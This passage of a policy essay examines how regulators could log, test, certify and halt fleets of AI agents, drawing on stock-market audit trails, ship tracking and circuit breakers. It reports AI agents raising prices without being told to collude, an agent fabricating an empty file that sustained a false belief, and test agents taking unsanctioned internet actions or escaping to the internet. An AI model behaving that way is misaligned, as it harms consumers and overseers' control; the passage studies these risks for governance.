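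Anthropic compares its arrangement with an NGO to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access is similar, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, and the bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave.

None of the announced assessments focuses on how one company's agents affect another's. Such assessments would also be technically harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results become less accurate when evaluators test several interacting agents instead of one model. The companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent any one of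 them from comparing the companies' records.

### Two precedents: share trading and ships

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Financial regulators lacked records linking orders across the many brokers and exchanges they had passed through, and took almost five months to publish an explanation. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for US shares and options from start to finish.

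Each broker and exchange records every step of an order with a precise time and submits the records by the next morning. The database links each order's records into a single history and checks the sending firm's records against the receiving firm's. Firms correct any errors, and regulators can then search the data. A record of handoffs between agents could work in much the same way.

Data volume would not necessarily be an obstacle. The audit trail can receive hundreds of billions of records a day, while Anthropic's monitor analysed just over a billion decisions in all of August. But an agent's message can be much longer than a share order, and its meaning is harder to standardise.

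The cost is a more serious warning. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost at most about $55 million a year to run, but the database's 2024 budget was roughly $250 million. Brokers did not start reporting until 2020, and the exchanges had to replace the first contractor. In 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the plan for sharing the costs. The database also omits futures, even though officials traced the start of the 2010 crash to a large sale of futures.

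Ship tracking is simpler. International rules require most large ships to carry a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and speed, usually every few seconds while it is moving. The system began as a way to avoid collisions, but coastguards and researchers now also use it to follow ships around the world.

| | Consolidated Audit Trail | Ship tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the record | Brokers and exchanges | The ship's transponder |
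| Who holds it | A central database | Anyone with a receiver |
| When an authority can see it | Within days | Almost immediately |
| Cost | Roughly $250 million budgeted for 2024 | A few thousand dollars per ship, plus receivers |
| Main weaknesses | Expensive, slow to build and limited to certain markets | Crews can switch it off or send false positions, and many vessels are exempt |

In 2024 Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with public tracking data and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from the data. They could count the missing vessels only because the satellite images were independent of the tracking data.

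For most agents, an inexpensive identifier like a ship's would be more proportionate than a complete central record. The higher cost of linked reporting is easier to justify in markets such as electricity or finance, where interactions between companies' agents could cause serious harm. With either approach, a regulator would need another way to find agents that do not report.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

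A personal assistant's log might reveal its user's illnesses, debts and friends. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put people in danger. Regulators can reduce these risks by using numbers instead of names and asking the issuer of a number whom it identifies only when they have a legal reason. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the audit trail, though investigators can still ask brokers for them. Even without a name, a long enough record of purchases and appointments may identify someone.

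Trade secrets can be hard to separate from the information a regulator needs. An instruction to a pricing agent may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of collusion. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality can read such material without publishing it, though the public would then have to trust the regulator's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. An embedded evaluator may have to negotiate over every disclosure.

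Any large store of linked records would attract attackers. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records could help criminals choose valuable targets. Regulators and evaluators are vulnerable too. Hackers entered the SEC's system for company filings in 2016. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models.

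It would therefore be safer for operators to keep the detailed logs while the regulator holds the register, the totals and the fingerprints that reveal tampering. The regulator could demand particular logs after an incident or a suspicious pattern. But an operator might delete its logs or go out of business, so companies running the riskiest fleets might have to leave a copy of them with an independent custodian.

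### Operators who never register

Anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent, and a criminal has little reason to register one. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a count of more than 135,000 installations of OpenClaw, the agent software associated with Moltbook, exposed to the public internet in 82 countries. Most of their owners may be harmless hobbyists, but a regulator could not tell from the count whether they are.

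Other companies could help find unregistered fleets. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can see which customers use it heavily, and cloud companies and banks can see large bills and payments. A regulator could compare these companies' records with the register, much as researchers compared satellite images with ship broadcasts. This would work less well for someone running an openly available model on their own computers.

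Websites could also offer agents a separate interface, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel, and require an identifier to use it. Faster service and higher usage limits would give legitimate operators a reason to use the channel. In an emergency, a website could close it while continuing to serve people. But an agent that can use an ordinary browser can also visit the site as a person would, and the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software are unreliable.

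## Testing a population of agents before deployment

Identifiers and logs help a regulator follow agents already in use. Tests before deployment could reveal harmful interactions sooner, but most safety tests examine models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Groups are harder to test because the result depends on which agents take part, how they are connected and how long they run.

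### Choosing which agents to test together

Suppose an online marketplace admits 50 types of agent, each with its own model, instructions and tools. A tester would have 50 cases to examine if testing them separately, and far more if testing them together.

| Types in the group | Possible groups | Runs needed, at 299 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About 15,000 |
| 2 | 1,225 | About 366,000 |
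| 3 | 19,600 | About 5.9 million |
| 4 | 230,300 | About 69 million |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | About 634 million |

Each group needs many test runs because agents can act differently each time. If a group fails in 1% of runs, the chance of completing n runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299.

The table leaves out groups that contain two agents of the same type. Including them raises the totals to 1,275 pairs and 22,100 groups of three. A tester shouldn't skip groups with copies of the same agent, because copies are especially likely to share a flaw.

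A large group of agents can behave well when a smaller one would not. In one pricing experiment, described below, three agents kept prices far above the competitive level while five barely raised them. A single run with ten types of agent therefore can't replace separate tests of the 45 pairs and 120 groups of three it contains. In practice, a tester has to choose the combinations that are most common or could do the most harm, and disclose which ones it left out.

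### Connections, time and the meaning of failure

Three agents can be connected in four ways that leave none isolated. They can form a chain with any one of them in the middle, or all be linked to one another. An agent that checks for mistakes may stop an error if it sits in the middle of the chain, but not if the other two can bypass it. Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same customer file, so a list of permitted messages does not show every connection.

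A short test may end before the group settles into its usual behaviour. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices. When none of the programs could work out what other prices would have earned, the market typically took about 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices. If each seller changed its price once a minute, that would take nearly 14 months, and a one-week test would cover only about 10,000 rounds.

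Failure is also harder to define. A tester can check one refund against the retailer's policy, but no single price is "wrong" when several sellers keep prices high. The tester has to calculate what prices would have been under competition and decide how large a difference is acceptable. Researchers can calculate competitive prices in a simulation because they invent the customers and know how they respond to prices. In a real market, a regulator would have to estimate that response. The regulator would also have to set the acceptable difference before the test, or an operator could argue afterwards that almost any result was normal.

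### Australia's framework

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 study by Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has the fullest official list of what to test for. It lists 25 risk factors, or conditions that make a failure more likely, and sorts failures between agents into four types.

| Type of failure | Example | Risk factors | Possible controls |
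|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | A booking agent guesses a missing departure city and buys the wrong ticket | Agents pass on work in free text, or companies use the same word differently | Forms with required fields; shared definitions |
| Propagation and contagion | One agent's mistake passes through every later step | Agents share a model or defer to the majority | A mix of models; a check of the final result against the original request |
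| Strategic and incentive failures | Pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement | Agents deal with each other repeatedly and gain at someone else's expense | Joint tests; monitoring of the whole market |
| Infrastructure and environment failures | Thousands of shopping agents switch supplier at once | Many agents react to the same signal | Delays before transactions; automatic pauses |

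The study also examines how groups of agents make four ordinary management tasks harder: finding out who caused an outcome, controlling what agents may do, supervising them and testing them. For instance, an agent without permission to make a payment might ask an agent with permission to make it. The second agent may comply because it assumes someone has approved the request.

The ability to run a realistic test depends on who controls the agents. A company with its own fleet can test all of its agents together in a closed environment. If several companies share a marketplace, its rules can require them to test their agents together. In an open population, an operator does not know which agents its own will meet. It can create stand-ins, perhaps copies of its own agent, but the results will depend heavily on how closely these resemble the real ones. A test can show that an unfamiliar agent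 is able to deceive, but cannot prove that it is unable to.

Gradient Institute recommends starting with a few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions, then adding more as evidence accumulates. Testers should deliberately cause faults, such as a corrupted message or an agent that stops responding, and see whether the other agents contain the problem. They should also test the human supervisors by planting known errors among the decisions staff review, while keeping their workload normal.

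The evidence behind the framework is uneven. It draws on more than 100 sources and on conversations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. These conversations suggested that businesses seldom connect agents on purpose. Agents that deal with customers usually hand a task over once instead of negotiating. Much of the evidence on more complex groups therefore comes from simulations and security demonstrations. The chapter on open environments is the most speculative, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen agents take over shared infrastructure at scale. The framework is more useful as a list of problems to test for than as a guide to how often each will happen.

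### Experiments on prices

Research on collusion between language models began with simulations in 2024. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a later review, reports that Fish and colleagues claimed to be the first to study whether such agents would raise prices without being told to collude.

In a 2024 experiment, AI agents raised prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose but did not prevent the increase. In another 2024 experiment, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated companies run by language models divided up markets without exchanging messages.

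Those early studies mostly tested similar agents against each other. Keppo and colleagues asked whether collusion survives when the agents differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and set prices over many rounds. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined what customers bought. The researchers made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

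A simple calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 once, after which both charge the competitive price and earn 6 per round. If δ is the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's, keeping the price high pays when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56.

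Both sellers have to be at least this patient. If one is not, it will undercut the other, which then has little reason to keep its price high.

The experiment broadly matched this reasoning.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
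| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent and a simpler program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The same patient agent was associated with a price rise of 22% when paired with one partner and 10% when paired with another, so testing that agent alone could not have produced a meaningful "collusion score". A tester also could not have predicted the result for three sellers from the result for two. Differences between agents often weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed.

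Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, and found similar patterns. Telling those agents to avoid collusion also changed their behaviour, so an operator's instructions can help. But the simulation cannot show how often collusion occurs in real shops, where customers, costs and competitors change. Five sellers might also have learned to collude if the experiment had lasted longer.

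Bichler and colleagues tested a harsher market, in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest one takes all the sales. They compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In one, the model chose a price every round after reading both sellers' recent prices. In the other, it read a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, gave ordinary software a set of probabilities for drawing the prices. Two sellers using the first method could keep prices high, while two using the second moved towards competitive prices.

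An operator might choose the second method because it makes fewer calls to the model and costs less. If the operator later switched to the first method, customers could pay more even though the model was the same. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a company deploys its agents as well as the agents' models and instructions.

Prices may not settle, either. When the researchers paired agents that used different methods, one agent sometimes set a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly. The prices kept moving, but both stayed above cost. An inspector who looked only for matching or stable prices could miss this pattern.

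Most such studies involve only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, and collusion is usually harder to sustain among more. Still, some evidence from real markets supports their findings. At the German petrol stations described earlier, margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software but not where only one had, so a trial at one station would have found nothing wrong.

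### Experiments on errors and false beliefs

Agents can also spread mistakes while trying to help each other. In a 2025 study by Barrak, cited by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Adding a checking agent is therefore not enough; a tester also has to plant errors and count how many the checker catches.

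Agents are especially bad at checking each other's work if they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. The models answered separately, so the study doesn't show how agents persuade one another in conversation.

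In experiments on groups of debating agents, adding one persuasive agent that argued for a false answer reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The debate questions had known answers, but many business decisions don't, so an operator might not notice that the group had gone wrong.

The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, shows how a false belief can persist. In mid-2025 four agents, running on models that included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. The o3 agent referred to a non-existent list of 93 contacts. When it asked for the list, the Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real.

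The agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent lost more than eight hours of working time before a person ended the search. This was a single episode without a comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. It does show that using models from different companies does not reliably prevent them.

The episode also exposes a weakness in existing tests. According to Gradient Institute, tests of conformity measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, but not whether it will abandon that answer when corrected. In a better test, testers would plant a false belief, let the group act on it for a while, then correct it and measure how long the agents take to recover.

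### The $10 million research call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the call. The call has four priority areas, and each points to something testers lack.

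| Priority area | What the funders want | What this implies is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable environments such as virtual marketplaces | A common way to compare test results |
| The science of agent networks | Research on how collective abilities emerge and how networks fail | A reliable way to predict a group's behaviour from its members |
| Stronger agent infrastructure | Stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitments | Evidence that these systems withstand attack |
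| Oversight and control | Ways to monitor deployed groups and limit harm | Monitoring that works at large scale |

Google DeepMind says that researchers lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how large groups of agents behave. A regulator that soon required companies to test groups of agents before deployment would therefore be asking them to use methods that researchers are still developing.

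Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, projects can last one or two years and receive up to $1 million each, so the fund could support ten of the largest projects or about 33 that cost $300,000 each. Companies can take part but cannot lead a project. The funders also ask whether the problem would probably go unsolved if left to commercial interests. A company has good reason to pay for tests of its own fleet, but less reason to build a shared environment that also helps its competitors.

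The funders planned to choose recipients in autumn 2026. Even projects that began immediately would mostly finish between late 2027 and late 2028. The EU's rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses take effect in December 2027, so companies may have to comply before much of this research is available.

### When a test causes harm

A realistic test gives agents real abilities, which they may use outside the test. The attack on Hugging Face and the three Anthropic break-ins mentioned earlier all happened during tests. None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part, but they had to deal with some of the consequences of the testing.

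The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 122 test runs, concentrated in 10 of the runs (about 8%). A small trial could easily have missed them. If each run had an independent 8% chance of such an action, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing none. The rate could be very different for other agents or tasks, and these figures do not measure how harmful the actions were.

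More test runs give better evidence but also create more opportunities for harm. At the institute's rate of unsanctioned actions, the 299 runs needed to detect a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would include about 25 runs with such actions. Testing agents as a group can add to the danger because they may combine what they discover, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Testers can reduce the risk by using imitation websites, invented data and credentials that work only inside the test. But these make the test less realistic, and an agent may behave differently if it can tell that its surroundings are artificial. Gradient Institute recommends that specialists test the barriers by trying to break out in the agent's place. It would make sense to do this before adding more agents or more powerful tools. Testers also need someone watching each run who can stop it, and a plan for warning any outside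 organisation that the agents reach.

A regulator that requires companies to test fleets should also set rules for the tests. Otherwise, it could increase the number of dangerous experiments while trying to make deployment safer.

### What a certificate could honestly certify

Many contracts still promise that an AI system will behave as specified, according to Lewis Silkin, although frontier models make that promise increasingly hard to keep. A certificate for a fleet should make a narrower claim. For the retailer's refund agents, it might read:

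> This fleet of 100 agents, using the listed model, instructions, tools and permissions, completed 299 simulated working days alongside two types of courier agent. It never paid more than $5,000 in invalid refunds in a single day.

If the simulated days were independent and realistic, this result would give 95% confidence that the fleet exceeds the limit on fewer than 1% of days. That still allows three or four bad days a year. The certificate would not cover the fleet's behaviour with a third type of courier agent, or kinds of harm that the tester did not measure.

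An inspector could reach firmer conclusions about limits that do not depend on the agents' judgement. Suppose the retailer's payment system rejects any refund that would take the day's total above $20,000. An inspector can check that the agents have no permission to change the limit and no other way to pay customers. If both are true, the limit should hold even when all 100 agents fail together, but it would not stop them from giving customers false information or leaking personal data.

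Tests of individual frontier models, such as those Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed, could provide useful evidence for a certificate but could not replace a test of the fleet. Many changes after the test should void the certificate or limit what it covers.

| Change | Effect on the certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Void until the fleet passes again | Every agent may acquire the same new flaw |
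| New tool, permission or connection | Void for the tasks affected | Agents can act on, or influence, something the test left out |
| Different information or timing for decisions | Void for pricing and similar tasks | Bichler and colleagues found that such choices can change prices |
| More agents than the tester examined | Does not cover the larger group | In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, a third seller raised prices further |
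| New type of outside agent | Does not cover dealings with it | An agent's behaviour depends on its partners |
| Unexpected results in use | Suspended while the operator investigates | The test may not have resembled real conditions |

The operator would know about most changes to its own fleet, but a developer might update a model without telling its customers. Certification would therefore work only if developers gave notice of updates or let operators keep using the version they had tested.

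Changes outside the fleet are harder to track. A competitor can replace its pricing agent overnight without telling anyone. The tools agents use also change quickly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites research by the UK AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A certificate should therefore expire on a fixed date even if the operator has changed nothing. A year, the interval between Illinois' audits, may be too long. The experiments do not establish the right interval, so a regulator could start with a short one for high-risk fleets and lengthen it if repeated tests give the same result.

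## Who can order a fleet to stop

Agents can keep running after their certificate expires, so someone has to order them to stop. Who should give that order depends on whether the problem lies with one agent, one operator's fleet or the interactions between many companies' agents.

| | One agent | One operator's fleet | Open agent population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it technically | The operator; a bank or website can also refuse to deal with it | The operator, or the developer if it hosts the model | Nobody alone; developers, cloud companies, marketplaces and payment firms can each stop a part |
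| Who may order it legally | The operator, or a court or regulator with power over the operator | The same, plus any authority that can restrict the model | Nobody, under the AI laws described so far |
| What else stops | Tasks the agent had begun and agents waiting for its work | A whole service, such as refunds | The ordinary business of every company that relies on those agents |

### One agent

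If one refund agent starts paying everyone who asks, the retailer can withdraw its permissions and shut it down. The law rarely has to intervene, because the retailer wants the agent to stop. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will also require an operator to suspend use of such a system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

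A bigger problem is that stopping an agent can leave work unfinished. The agent may have cancelled a customer's order but not yet returned the money, or it may have handed part of the job to another agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore say that authorised overseers should be able to stop a single action or the whole agent, and that the system should track any work the agent has delegated. They also call for a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to have been unnecessary.

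### One operator's fleet

An operator can stop a whole fleet quickly if all its agents depend on something it controls. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise its research jobs to use a model. The company says it can cut off a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room fails, all the jobs stop. OpenAI has accepted the risk of halting harmless research to avoid running agents it cannot stop.

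Companies that can't quickly stop their automated systems can lose a lot of money in minutes. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading was under way, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. EU rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The AI Act has no equivalent for a fleet that falls outside its high-risk categories.

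A developer that hosts a model can also cut off the operators that use it. Cutting them all off would be useful if the model had a dangerous flaw, but it would stop every customer's agents, including those doing essential work. The developer would have no such control over an openly available model running on an operator's own computers.

Authorities can order an operator to stop if they have legal grounds. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within days and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act without an AI law because it alleged a breach of privacy law and there was a single company it could order to stop. If the European Commission used its power to restrict a model's access to the EU market, that would have a similar effect on every fleet using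 the model.

Courts usually take longer. The California Attorney General filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all its incidents, though OpenAI calls its response extensive and transparent. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster than final ones, but an authority will struggle to show that a temporary order is needed if it cannot see the fleet's records.

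### The companies' own pauses in 2026

No authority ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop anything after the summer's incidents. Both companies paused some of their own work.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Use of its most advanced models in research that could run code or reach the internet | Varied; some work was still paused on 18 August |
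| OpenAI, summer | The attack, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed its disclosure of three break-ins during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
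| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons for its summer pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI gave the end date for the largest run in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

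OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents test its barriers and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI will keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

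The pauses show that a company that controls the computers can stop expensive work within days. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop in time. OpenAI's pauses followed a serious attack and a second escape, and the company chose what to stop and when to resume. By OpenAI's account, none of its pauses covered the agents its customers were running.

Outsiders also had little opportunity to check whether OpenAI was ready to resume. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a board committee may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI reached agreements with four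 outside evaluators in November, after training had resumed.

#### The cost of pausing alone

OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. It wants common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but it has not said who would enforce them. Hassabis has proposed a slowdown coordinated by a standards body, which could reduce the same disadvantage.

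A developer can choose to pause despite competition. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety or security progress by January. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the company said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wants legal requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

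Anthropic's CEO has made proposals that would let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company would then have to justify continuing, rather than an overseer having to prove that it should stop. Both proposals cover building and releasing models, but neither would give anyone the power to interrupt dealings between agents that different companies are already running.

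### How US stock markets halt

Stock markets have rules for stopping many companies' automated systems at once. The United States tightened its rules after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint findings that September. They described a chain of reactions between trading programs:

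1. At 2:32 pm an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them.
3. These traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.
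4. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few new buyers.
5. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
6. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply. With so few buyers left, some shares changed hands for a cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal.

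The futures exchange disputed the importance of the large sale, and US authorities later accused a British trader of contributing to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel. But the official account shows how a program could follow its instructions exactly and still speed up a fall in prices, because it treated trading among other programs as real demand.

#### The 7%, 13% and 20% rules

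A market-wide halt already existed in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, so the crash did not trigger it. In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds, which took effect the following year. They measure how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's halts would work as follows:

| Fall | Index level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
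| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

The current rules would have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, because the S&P 500 fell by more than 8% at its lowest point that day. They first stopped trading in March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 caused four 15-minute halts in ten days. Prices fell further after some of these halts. A halt gives people time to check information and find buyers, but anyone with a good reason to sell will still have it when trading resumes.

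Badly chosen thresholds for halting trading can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016 China introduced stock market halts at falls of 5% and 7%. The levels were so close that many investors apparently rushed to sell before the second halt. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system.

Partial halts carry their own risk. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in individual securities, many of them funds that hold shares. Traders found it harder to value a fund when they could not trade some of the shares it held.

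### What agents lack

A market halt depends on several conditions, and an open population of agents meets few of them.

| Condition | US share trading | Open agent population |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure of trouble | The S&P 500, calculated continuously | None; a surge in transactions might mean a fault or a busy shopping day |
| Few places to stop | A small number of exchanges, all using the same rule | Many websites, payment systems, cloud services and private computers |
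| Legal authority | The SEC approves the rules and can itself suspend trading | No regulator has a comparable power under the AI laws described earlier |
| Known participants | Registered brokers | Many operators that no authority has identified |
| A safe way to wait | Investors still own their shares during a halt | A delivery, payment or medical task may be half finished |
| An orderly restart | Exchanges hold auctions to set opening prices | No common procedure |

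Governments may have general emergency powers, but lawmakers mostly designed these for events such as wars, floods and epidemics. To use them against agents, an authority would probably have to name particular companies or services, and the harm could spread before it finished doing so.

Some smaller groups of agents meet the conditions. An online marketplace can measure its own transactions, knows its sellers and can stop taking orders. An electricity grid is another good candidate, because its frequency is a single measure of whether supply matches demand, and its operator already has emergency procedures. Regulators could start with halts in markets like these instead of seeking one switch for all agents.

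### Sandbox economies

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed building similar controls into the markets where agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. Sandbox economies vary in whether someone designed them or they grew without a plan, and in their permeability, meaning how much they and the human economy can affect each other.

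| | Boundary mostly closed | Boundary open |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market that uses invented money | A marketplace where agents spend real money under agreed rules |
| Unplanned | Agents trade mainly with each other because dealing with people or banks is difficult | Agents buy and sell across the internet with their users' money |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned, open economy of AI agents to emerge unless companies or governments intervene. At the extreme, it would be the existing economy with agents taking part. A crash among agents could then spread to people's savings and businesses, much as a fall in futures prices spread to shares in 2010.

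A boundary around the agents' market could slow this down. Agents might use a special currency that people can exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. The market's operators could also restrict which outside data agents receive and require approval before an agent's decisions affect anything outside the market.

#### The proposed market rules

*Distributional AGI Safety* sets out rules for such a market. Each agent would have an identifier linked to a verified owner. Agents might pay a small charge for each interaction, to discourage floods of low-value requests. Before an agent took on a high-stakes task, its owner might have to deposit money, which the owner would lose if the agent behaved maliciously or negligently.

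The market would also have circuit breakers. These might respond to a sudden rise in transactions, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with speed limits or higher charges for the agents or part of the market involved. In the most serious cases, the system would pause all "non-essential" activity, and full operation would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

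This is more flexible than a single threshold, but harder to set. Price falls of 7% are rare, and regulators had decades of data when they chose that figure. Nobody has comparable records for agent markets, so operators would have to learn what is normal while the agents were changing.

#### Who runs the boundary?

An agent market must affect the outside world to be useful, but each connection that lets it do so can also carry harm. Human approval offers limited protection because people cannot check thousands of decisions a second. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest testing different designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

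*Virtual Agent Economies* does not settle who would be in charge. It describes permeability as the combined result of many people's choices, which no single company or government controls. A marketplace could close its own boundary, but it would lose fees during the halt and might lose customers to a competitor that stayed open. US stock exchanges face less of this pressure because they all have to stop together. A sandbox economy would need a similar common rule and someone able to enforce it against the market's owners.

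The safeguards might also make careful agents slower and more expensive. Operators would then have a reason to prefer markets with weaker rules, unless customers paid more for certified agents or the law required certification.

### False alarms and late action

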